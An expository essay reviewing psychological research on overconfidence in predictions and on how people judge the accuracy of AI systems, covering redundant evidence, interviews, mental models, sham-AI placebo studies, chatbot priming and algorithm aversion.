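Adding a second, independent test raises the correlation with the outcome from 0.40 to 0.57, while adding an overlapping test raises it only to 0.42. Yet a person's scores on the overlapping tests are usually much closer together, so the pair that predicts less accurately looks more consistent. If the two tests are perfectly correlated, the correlation with the outcome stays at 0.40, because repeating the same measurement adds no information.

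Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to predict grade averages from two pairs of aptitude tests. Participants knew that all four tests predicted grades equally well and that the tests in only one pair were correlated with each other. They were more confident when predicting from the correlated pair, even though it was the weaker predictor, and this held whatever level of grades they predicted.

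Agreement between scores sometimes justifies a bolder prediction. For someone who scores one standard deviation above average on two tests, the best prediction is 0.8 standard deviations above average if the tests are independent and only 0.44 if they overlap. But someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one independent test and exactly average on the other should also receive a prediction of 0.8, with the same margin of error. In the standard linear model, agreement between one person's scores doesn't affect the accuracy of the prediction. That model may not hold everywhere. For example, a large gap between two scores could mean that the person misunderstood one of the tests.

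### More information, more confidence

People can also gain confidence from information that barely improves their accuracy. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a young man's case file in four instalments. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and said how likely they were to be right. Guessing would get 20% right, since each question had five options. Between the first instalment and the last, the judges' accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

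Extra information can make predictions worse. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked 76 students to interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. The interviewers also learned the student's earlier grade average and that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most of them also predicted the grade average of a student they had not interviewed.

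Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades. The same participants' predictions without an interview had a correlation of 0.61. If participants had simply repeated the earlier grade average after the interviews, the correlation would have been 0.65. Dana and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to dilution, in which irrelevant information makes people rely less on good information.

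Interviewers in one group could ask only questions with two possible answers, and halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer by an arbitrary rule. The answer was yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. None of the interviews broke down. On a four-point scale, these interviewers gave an average of 3.31 to the statement that they had obtained valuable information, compared with 3.00 among interviewers who had received truthful answers to the same kind of question. The difference was not significant, but the random answers showed no sign of making interviewers more doubtful.

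Interviewers can make sense of almost any answer by revising their interpretation as they go. Dana and colleagues describe a job candidate who arrived 25 minutes late because someone had given her the wrong time. She thought she was five minutes early. She got the job, and one of the interviewers later praised her for staying composed after arriving so late. Nobody had asked a question that could have revealed the real reason for her composure.

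In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews, some with random answers throughout. Afterwards they learned that half of the recordings were random and said which kind they thought they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine. Interviews did not harm predictions this time, with a correlation of 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that people value useless interviews. The first experiment had only seven semester averages to predict, so a different set of interviewees might have given a different result. Its participants also reported whether the interview had been informative, which is close to reporting how confident they were in the prediction but not quite the same.

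Even so, when 169 other students read about the methods and ranked them by how much they would help with accurate prediction, 57% put an interview with random answers above no interview.

Confidence is sometimes justified. Kahneman accepts that experts can have sound intuitions when their field is regular enough to be predictable and they have had good feedback on their mistakes. He thinks many doctors meet both conditions but stock pickers do not. He obtained eight years of results for about 25 wealth advisers and compared their rankings in every pair of years. The average correlation was 0.01, so advisers who did well in one year were no more likely than others to do well in another. The firm based bonuses on these results, and its executives had expected the correlation to be low but not zero.

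### Does the illusion carry over to a machine's predictions?

In all of these experiments, people judged their own predictions or the evidence they would use to make them. When people read an algorithmic prediction, by contrast, the algorithm has already weighed the evidence. The illusion could still arise if readers look at the inputs, form their own expectation and feel reassured when the algorithm's output matches it. This is an inference from the older research, but recent experiments have tested parts of it.

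The study closest to this question is *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, by Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026). They built a deliberately crude system that predicted every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and every other graduate would pass. Most candidates in the data had passed, so the system was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

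The 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. They all saw the candidate's profile, the system's prediction and a note about who had developed the system. One group saw nothing else, and a second also saw statistics on the system's accuracy. A third group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's and short profiles of three similar candidates. The additional information was correct, but it did not show that the system used only race and gender.

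People who saw all the information agreed with the system 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also overrelied on it more, with 89% of their mistakes coming from following the system when it was wrong, compared with 75% in the other groups. They reported more trust in the system than the least-informed group. Twelve of the 28 people in the least-informed group noticed a problem with race or gender in the predictions, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the system made its decisions.

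The accuracy statistics alone did not increase agreement, which suggests that the details about individual candidates were more persuasive. Those details may have helped participants build a plausible story about why a candidate would fail, as the representativeness account implies, or may simply have overwhelmed them. Correll and colleagues varied how much information people saw but not whether it all pointed to the same outcome, and they measured agreement and trust rather than perceived accuracy. Their results therefore support the idea that superfluous detail makes people more willing to accept a machine's prediction, but do not test whether coherent inputs have the same effect.

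A second experiment suggests that people may confuse their own reading of the evidence with an understanding of the system. Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked people to predict the output of a system that judged the sentiment of sentences from estimates of how positive or negative each word was. When the researchers added random noise to those estimates, participants became worse at predicting what the system would do but rated it no less predictable. The researchers suspect, but have not yet tested, that participants had already judged the sentences for themselves, which gave them a false sense of understanding the system.

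Some people also trust an AI system more because of the amount of data behind it. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some respondents thought that AI might know more than any single expert because it can draw on more databases. Another respondent trusted it less because not all of its online sources would be factual. These are remarks, not experimental results, but the respondent who trusted it less had the better argument. More data improves a prediction only if it is relevant, reliable and different from what the system already has. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a case in which machine-learning methods predicted poorly despite having 12,942 input features. Possible reasons include too few cases for so many features, inaccurate or incomplete data, and outcomes that are partly random.

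Overlapping clues add little new information even when an algorithm combines them, though it is less certain that they also make people overconfident in the algorithm's predictions. A hiring tool might display high scores for confidence, communication and leadership, all calculated from the same video of an applicant speaking fluently. A manager could easily read these as three separate reasons to hire the applicant, when they may mostly reflect the same evidence. If the tool uses a properly fitted regression model, it will predict only modestly above-average performance for most impressive applicants, because the model pulls predictions based on weak evidence toward the average, a correction the Israeli officers failed to make. The manager may well find that forecast less convincing than a more extreme one. Researchers could test whether agreement among scores raises confidence by showing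 people predictions from equally valid tools, varying only how closely the displayed scores agree, and asking how accurate each prediction is likely to be.

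## What do people believe about how AI systems predict?

People can expect a prediction to be accurate before they see it or any of the evidence behind it. A manager who believes that hiring software is objective will be inclined to agree with its report on an applicant before reading it. This expectation comes from the manager's mental model of the software, which includes beliefs about what information it uses, how it uses that information and where it makes errors.

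The cognitive scientist Donald Norman observed a wide variety of people at different tasks and concluded, in a 1983 chapter excerpted by Perlego, that their mental models are incomplete. He also found the models unstable, because people forget the details of systems they haven't used for a while. People are poor at "running" a model, which means working out in their heads what the system will do next, and they confuse similar devices. Such confusion could easily cause trouble with AI, because people use that term for chatbots, credit scores and programs that rank job applicants. Someone who admires one of these may expect as much of the others.

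People can form expectations about a system's accuracy from even a sketchy model of how it works. For *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, Grill and Andalibi (2022) interviewed 13 American social media users in 2019 and asked them to imagine that a platform was inferring their emotions from their posts. Nobody saw any output, yet several had a view on how accurate it would be. One expected good predictions because "there's just so much data available out there" about what people buy and post. Another expected mistakes because posts show only a small part of anyone's life. A third thought that "our technology is smart enough". The first two based their expectations on what the system takes in, and the third on what it does.

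### Common beliefs about machines

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar coined the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are objective and precise. The rule is partly right, because a program that follows a fixed procedure gives the same answer to identical cases, which people often fail to do. But it can also repeat the same mistake, or make more mistakes about some groups than others. Grill and Andalibi mention commercial face-recognition products that were much less accurate for Black women than for white men.

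Automation researchers call a more extreme belief the perfect automation schema. People who hold it expect a machine to be right almost always, so a single error shocks them. Their sharp loss of confidence can be reasonable given what they believed, even though the belief itself was unreasonable. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a system is right 99% of the time, but allows a 10% chance that it is right only 70% of the time. An error is 30 times as likely from the weaker system (30% against 1%). By Bayes's rule, one error lowers the probability that the user has the better system from 90% to about 23%. A correct answer would have raised it only to about 93%.

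*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) partly supports the idea that people initially expect too much of AI. Participants in the experiment tended to overestimate how well AI agents would perform relative to themselves, which is a weaker belief than expecting AI to be nearly perfect.

Some people also believe that a system can reveal their inner self. In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015), Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues studied how people reacted to a program that inferred their personality and values from their social media posts. Participants found their profiles "creepily accurate" and felt unqualified to change them much, because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. All but one of the 18 volunteers agreed that the program had captured their personality, according to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*. Some of them rarely posted, which could have been a reason for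 doubt, but one was "a little shocked that it works so well" on so few tweets. The participants were judging how accurate their profiles seemed, and had no one else's profile for comparison.

Warshaw and Woodruff (2016), in *Intuitions, analytics, and killing ants*, interviewed 21 adults with a high school education and found that few thought companies could infer anything deeply personal. Some expected companies to stereotype people from demographic details such as age or income. Others expected computers to process online behaviour but draw only obvious conclusions from it. The volunteers in the earlier study came from a business in the San Francisco Bay Area and had just read their own profiles. Either their background or that experience could explain why they were more likely to believe that companies could make personal inferences.

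Grill and Andalibi's interviewees disagreed about whether a computer could detect their true feelings. One said that people "brand themselves all the time on social media", so her pictures might not show how she felt. Another pointed out that humans have evolved to read each other's emotions and still get them wrong. Researchers also disagree. Many emotion-recognition systems are based on the assumption that there are a few universal emotions, such as fear and joy, which a program can label correctly or incorrectly. Other researchers hold that emotions depend on culture and situation. If they are right, a label such as "sad" may leave out much of what a person feels even when it is correct.

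Many people also believe that machines cannot handle unique cases. One interviewee objected that platforms take a small portion of somebody's life and end up "grouping them with other people". Another expected fairly good guesses but thought statistics could never capture everything about an individual. A statistical prediction about one person does depend on data about others, but so does a doctor's prediction, since a doctor's experience comes from earlier patients. The objection is stronger when a person resembles hardly anyone in the data, or when the decisive fact is missing from it. For example, a program that predicts exam results from earlier marks cannot account for a student breaking her wrist yesterday, whereas her teacher may notice the cast.

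People may also overestimate how unusual they are. Forer thought his students overlooked their own traits in other people. Someone who does this will think their case is unique even when the data contain thousands of similar ones.

### Generalising from a few answers

Once people start using a system, they try a few questions and infer from the answers how it would do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these inferences. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

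For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. People mainly generalised between questions that seemed related, and wrong answers affected them more than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a program on the responses, and it estimated the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty probably matters too. A correct answer to an easy question about colours gives people little reason to think the model can do advanced chemistry, but a wrong one makes them doubt it.

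These are sensible inferences about people, but they were wrong for Llama-2, a language model from 2023. Respondents who saw it work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do arithmetic, but it then got a simple sum wrong. It correctly tracked which footballer was playing where in one question but failed another with nearly the same wording. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed one about whether stabbing someone or taking away a son's games was clearly wrong.

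Uneven abilities can make a more capable system less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. With the weaker model, the user correctly learns to ask only about arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. With the stronger one, the user assumes that a model that can do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus, asks all 300 questions, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the user scores 100 with the weaker model and 200 − 100*c* with the stronger one, so the stronger model is worse for the user whenever a wrong answer loses more than a right one gains.

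Vafa and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight real models by comparing the models' answers with the expectations people would probably have formed. GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight, scoring 0.569, when a mistake counted no more than a correct answer. When a mistake counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 matched them worst, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. However, the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is narrow, and the expectations came from the trained program, not from people using each model. The result therefore supports the claim that large models can encourage overconfidence more strongly than the claim that GPT-4 was worse than Alpaca for cautious users.

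In school mathematics, people's main mistake was to assume that problems that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was uncorrelated with how many people found a problem difficult. Participants who predicted its performance still expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. Their estimates fell with difficulty about half as steeply as estimates of another person's performance, when they should not have fallen at all. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after seeing it solve a hard one.

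When a person fails an easy problem, it is strong evidence that they can't solve harder ones. Suppose that 1% of people who can do calculus would get an easy sum wrong, compared with 20% of those who can't. A mistake then multiplies the odds that someone can't do calculus by 20. If AI systems get such sums wrong 18% of the time whether or not they can do calculus, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a mistake gives no information about whether a system can do calculus.

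Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether practice would correct the assumption. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose one or the other for ten easy problems and ten hard ones.

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that people find easy | 78% | 66% |
| Problems that people find hard | 23% | 66% |

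Choosing a human for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones gives the best expected score, 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone. But someone who sees AI outperform humans by 43 points on hard problems may conclude that it is more able in general, and therefore better at easy problems too. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants chose it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% made the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

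The same assumption can make people reject a system that usually works. Dewey, a chatbot that answered parenting questions, gave mostly highly useful answers but sometimes misunderstood what a parent was asking. Dreyfuss and Raux imagine a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat is as useless as one about baby food, but a person might make the first mistake. In their field experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw real errors that other parents had rated as equally useless. Of those who saw the less human-like errors, 39% then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

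People also seem to project their own tastes and choices onto AI, in addition to assuming that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) calls this self-projection and distinguishes it from the earlier findings, which concerned questions with factual answers. Someone who makes this mistake may assume that a chatbot's advice is what they would have decided themselves with more time.

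ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama-2 are long out of date, and their particular failures are not a reliable guide to current systems, but people may still bring the same assumptions to newer ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

### Knowing where a system errs

A user who knows that a system is right 80% of the time still needs to know which cases it gets right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. To test how well people learn this boundary, they had online workers play a game. In each round, an AI called Marvin judged whether an object on an assembly line was defective, and the worker either accepted the judgement or pressed a button to get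 the correct answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

If the chance that Marvin is right is *p*, accepting earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 16 cents, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. If Marvin is right in 80 rounds out of 100, a worker who always accepts gains $3.20 and loses $3.20, and so ends up with the same amount as a worker who never accepts. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong keeps the whole $3.20. Marvin is equally accurate in both cases, so the second worker earns more only because of a better mental model of when Marvin is wrong.

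The workers learned when to override Marvin, but often slowly. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on several small blue ones, and later on a red one again. She worked out that colour was irrelevant only after these losses. Workers scored lower when two rules described Marvin's errors instead of one, and generally lower when the objects had more features.

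Random errors were harder still. In one version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. Even after many rounds, only about half of the workers made the best choice. Bansal and colleagues had removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who were not trying. If some of those workers were trying but confused, the results overstate how easily people learn.

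Marvin was a simulation, so progress in AI since 2019 does not make the findings obsolete, but they apply less directly to language models. Llama-2 could answer one football question and fail a nearly identical one, so nobody could describe its errors with a rule as simple as "small circles". Kang and colleagues' 2026 experiment with a noisy system suggests that people may also not notice that they have failed to learn the pattern.

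A good mental model can also become outdated when the system improves. Bansal and colleagues found in earlier work that replacing a system with a more accurate one can lower the joint performance of person and machine. This happens when the new system makes mistakes on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

### Do people understand human judgement any better?

Many people complain that they cannot see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, but they are less troubled by judges and doctors, whose reasoning they cannot see either. In 2022, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human experts (described in Young, 2022, *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*). Participants read about a human expert or an algorithm assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in a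 scan, or choosing whom to hire from video interviews. In all three cases, they said they understood the human's process better than the algorithm's.

Other participants first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would make the decision, which tends to make people more realistic about what they understand. Their ratings fell for both, but more for the human expert, and in some cases the difference disappeared. Much of the apparent advantage of human judgement came from people overestimating how well they understood it.

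Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises because people assume that experts think as they do. When participants learned that non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending, they felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. When they thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they felt they understood the radiologist less, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people expected a task's difficulty for humans to affect AI's performance about half as much as another person's.

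In five experiments from 2021 with 2,699 people, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that participants thought they understood how doctors make decisions better than they did, and that this contributed to their reluctance to use medical AI. Keane and Tewari argue almost the opposite about chatbots, whose opacity they see as a source of authority, though their argument rests on an analogy with oracles rather than on experiments. The two views are compatible, because a patient may want reasons from anyone who proposes to treat them, while a person who consults an oracle may prefer not to see how it works.

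Feeling that one understands a system is also different from believing that it is accurate. Young points out that people may trust a judge without any explanation of the judge's reasoning, because becoming a judge takes years of training and stiff competition. An algorithm with a good record of correct decisions would deserve trust on the same grounds, so the way to decide whether to trust one is to check its record.

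### How accurate are AI forecasts now?

For public events, AI forecasts are now about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. *AI forecasting in 2026* records that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of about 550 entrants in summer 2025, and that another came 33rd out of about 1,130 in spring 2026. The improvement was so sudden that beliefs about AI forecasting formed that spring were out of date by the autumn.

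*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a separate benchmark and reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

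A system can reach this level partly by using other people's forecasts well. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters could see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by repeating the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. A user who wants to know whether an event will happen can still reasonably rely on these forecasts, because using the market price does not make them less accurate. But the result suggests that they are most dependable where plenty of public information already exists.

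Predictions about individual lives start with much less information. The best-known test, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* discusses, is the Fragile Families Challenge. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published its results in 2020. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child, and 160 teams used the records up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four. They did little better than a simple model with four inputs.

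Those figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.45 and 0.22, similar to those the Israeli officers achieved. Even today's models, which are far stronger than those of 2020, cannot recover facts that nobody recorded, and data collected by age nine cannot include an illness or job loss that happens when the child is 14.

Newer evidence about individuals mostly concerns their present traits, which should be easier to infer than their future. But when Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models infer traits from interviews, the results matched people's questionnaire scores only weakly. Matšenas and colleagues (2026) got a closer match from conversations that the model guided, so better information may help a lot. Neither study tested whether the model could predict what a person would do later.

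Someone who hears that AI won a forecasting contest may reasonably trust it more about elections. If they also trust its view of whether their marriage will last, they are generalising, as Vafa's respondents did, to a question that only looks similar. The system can draw on polls, prices and past results to predict an election, but it may have only one partner's account of an argument to predict the future of a marriage.

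## Does a prediction seem more accurate when people are told it comes from AI?

To test whether people's beliefs about AI affect how accurate its predictions seem, researchers show everyone the same prediction but tell some people that it came from a machine and others that it came from a human. Because only the label differs, any difference in ratings that is too large to be chance must come from the label. In these experiments, people expect more from AI than from no help at all, but labeling a prediction as a machine's rather than a human's either makes little difference or lowers its ratings.

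### Profiles from computers and from people

The earliest experiments used Barnum profiles. In 1972, Snyder and Larson gave students a general personality description as a computer printout or in handwriting. The students' accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two, although Dickson and Kelly quote the experimenters as noticing a slight tendency to rate the computer-scored version higher. The average rating was also the same, 4.6, whether students thought a clinical psychologist or a graduate student had analysed their test.

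In 1984, Baillargeon and Danis tested whether a computer's prestige would make people more willing to accept an unflattering profile, as a person's high status does. They varied the profile's format and how flattering it was, and found no sign that the computer's prestige had this effect.

A 1975 experiment by Orpen and Jamotte is harder to interpret. They told people that a computer, a psychologist or a fellow student had analysed their test, with 29 people in each group. Dickson and Kelly give the average rating as 3.48 for both the computer and the psychologist and 2.37 for the fellow student, yet report no significant differences. This is very hard to reconcile with the size of the gap. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be √(2/29), or about 0.26, and a gap of 1.11 would be more than four standard errors.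 The 2.37 may be a misprint for 3.37, which would fit the reported result and still leave the computer and the psychologist with equal ratings.

With 29 people in each group, a difference in these experiments had to reach about half a point to be statistically significant, so the experimenters would usually have missed a quarter-point preference for computers. A label also has little room to raise ratings that are already as high as 4.6.

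People in the 1970s may have expected less of a "computer" than people now expect of "AI". Langer and colleagues found that people consider the same system more complex and more competent when it is called "AI" than when it is called a "computer", although in some uses the AI label lowered their trust and made the system seem less fair. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) describes this finding and one by Leffrang and Mueller, who relabelled an ordinary statistical model as AI. The new label changed people's opinion of the model but not how much they followed its advice.

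### The placebo effect of AI

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Researchers have looked for a similar effect using sham AI, a system they describe as AI although its output is random, fixed or written in advance.

1. They read that an AI will watch them through their webcam, detect stress and adjust the difficulty.
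2. They expect to solve more puzzles than they would without it.
3. An easy puzzle happens to follow a mistake, and they think the AI is helping. When a hard one follows a mistake, they make nothing of it.
4. Afterwards, they say that they did better with the AI.

The third step is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. One step doesn't always lead to the next. Someone may expect a better prediction, notice no difference and say so. The description has then raised their expectations without producing a placebo effect.

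Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments for *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. In the first, with 255 people in the analysis, three groups solved puzzles. One group expected no AI, one expected an AI that responded to their mistakes, and one expected an AI that read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam. Nobody actually had any help. People who thought the AI was responding to their mistakes had higher expectations of their performance than people who expected no AI, and they also rated their performance higher afterwards. Both effects were small (r = 0.24 before and 0.17 after, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the largest possible). The webcam story did not significantly change either rating, although people who heard it were more inclined to believe that the puzzles had adapted to their stress.

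In the second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. Now that each person could compare the two, the effect was much larger, at 0.64 before they started and 0.45 afterwards. On average, they had expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the sham AI and 21 without it. They solved about 24 both times (61.2% with it and 60.8% without), so they had predicted their score with the AI correctly but underestimated how well they would do alone.

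People who expected more help from the AI also tended to do relatively better with it (r = 0.28). Kosch and colleagues treat this as partial support for the idea that belief can improve performance. But they did not control how much help each person expected, so something else, such as the order in which people did the two halves of the experiment, could explain the correlation.

### Can a label improve performance?

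One later experiment did find better performance with a sham AI, though the improvement was tiny. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people identify letters flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Participants wore electrodes on one hand, and for half of the 400 trials they were supposed to believe that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress. Some had read that the system improved performance, and the others that it worsened performance, raised stress and was unreliable.

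Even the people who had read the negative description tended to expect better results with the AI. Across both groups, participants estimated their score at about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They got about 180 letters right either way (90.1% with the sham AI and 89.4% without it). Their average response time was 604 milliseconds with the sham AI and 611 without it. Practice made more difference, cutting response times by 23 milliseconds between the first half of the experiment and the second.

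There is also reason to doubt that the label caused the gain. Kloft and colleagues analysed more than 22,000 individual responses, which makes a small difference look more certain than it would if each person counted once. If each of the 58 people is counted once, the gain in speed of 0.12 standard deviations is about 0.9 standard errors from zero (0.12 × √58 ≈ 0.9). If belief in the AI had produced the gain, we would expect it to be larger among people who said afterwards that they had believed in the AI than among those who had not, but it was not.

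The high expectations are better established. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half expected less of the AI than the others and did not expect it to help them get more letters right, but they still expected to be faster and do better overall.

A 2026 experiment found the same optimism but no placebo effect on questionnaires or performance. Von Felten and colleagues had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The students did this three times, believing once that the mouse had no AI support, once that AI was predicting their movements, and once that AI was reading signals from a sensor under their other hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average expectation was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for both AI versions. Afterwards, they did not rate either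 AI version as significantly easier to use or less work, and their speed and accuracy were practically the same each time.

In interviews, though, students called the "predictive" mouse "smoother" and "faster", and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. Their interview and questionnaire answers may differ because people feel encouraged to describe a difference in an interview, while each questionnaire covered only the round they had just finished. With 28 students, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. The sensor version's average usability score was lower than the plain mouse's, at 73 versus 83 out of 100, although the main test found no significant difference. One student mentioned having to concentrate on the hand resting on the sensor.

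### One chatbot, three descriptions

Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, tested descriptions of an AI's intentions. They told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot cared about them, that it would try to manipulate them, or that it had no motives. Giving people a belief in advance like this is called priming. Everyone then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour. According to Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the people who were told that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those who were told that it was manipulative.

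About half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. Their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were as follows.

| Rating of the GPT-3 chatbot | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Effective in giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |

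The gap in trust between the caring and manipulative descriptions is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for the effect of a short statement. Ratings of the advice followed a different pattern, rising by almost a point when the chatbot was called caring but barely falling when it was called manipulative.

The other participants talked to ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot designed in the 1960s, and the descriptions had no significant effect on trust, empathy or the rating of its advice. Average trust was about 2 in all three groups. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also asked whether the chatbot often said things that made no sense, and the averages for ELIZA were above 6 out of 7. A kind description evidently could not make up for the nonsensical replies. Descriptions may have more influence today if they need a reasonably good conversation to work, because current chatbots are far better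 than GPT-3, but the 2023 experiment did not test them.

Unlike in the experiments with personality profiles, participants in this experiment did not all receive the same output, because the chatbot's replies depended on what each person wrote. Zewe describes a feedback loop in which people who think a chatbot is caring write to it more warmly and get warmer answers, while suspicious people write less warmly and get less warm answers.

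The evidence for the loop is mixed. Among people who ended up thinking GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and the chatbot's became more negative during the conversation. Among those who thought it was caring, only the chatbot's messages became more positive, and only on one of two measures. Both analyses grouped people by their beliefs after the conversation, so a bad conversation may have made people suspicious, rather than their suspicion making the conversation go badly.

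### When the machine gets less credit

People in one loan experiment judged estimates less favorably when told that a machine had made them. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people ten loan applicants, each with an estimate of how likely the applicant was to repay. Some participants read that the estimates came from a "credit analyst", and others that they came from a "statistical model". After judging each estimate, they learned whether the applicant had repaid. Six of the ten estimates were right, and the other four wrongly predicted that applicants who repaid would default.

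Although the estimates were identical, participants rated the model as less accurate than the analyst by 0.27 standard deviations and less fair by 0.33. The largest gap, 0.53, was in whether they thought their own bank should use it.

Participants rated the model and the analyst about equally until they saw the first mistake, after which the ratings diverged. The quick loss of faith in the model fits the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines are almost always right. But people with that expectation should also have started with more faith in the model than in the analyst.

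The kind of mistake may matter too. For about half of the participants, all four mistakes were about women, and the first one lowered the model's perceived accuracy by 0.71 standard deviations more than the analyst's. When the mistakes fell equally on men and women, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. With roughly 45 people in each version for each label, this does not prove that only biased mistakes produce such a difference. Some participants were very lenient towards the analyst. One who had seen the analyst predict that every woman would default wrote, "I think he/she was very fair."

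### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the sham AI experiments compared AI with no help, whereas the loan experiment and the early Barnum experiments compared it with a human. A person can expect AI to be better than nothing and still prefer an expert. Von Felten and colleagues also asked students how they would perform "compared to the other configurations", which made it fairly obvious which mouse was supposed to be better. The large rise in expectations is therefore weak evidence on whether a prediction seems more accurate coming from AI than from a psychologist.

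Visible mistakes probably matter too. The loan assessor's label made no clear difference until people saw an estimate turn out wrong. A Barnum profile is rarely so visibly wrong, which could be why the computer and the psychologist did equally well in the 1970s.

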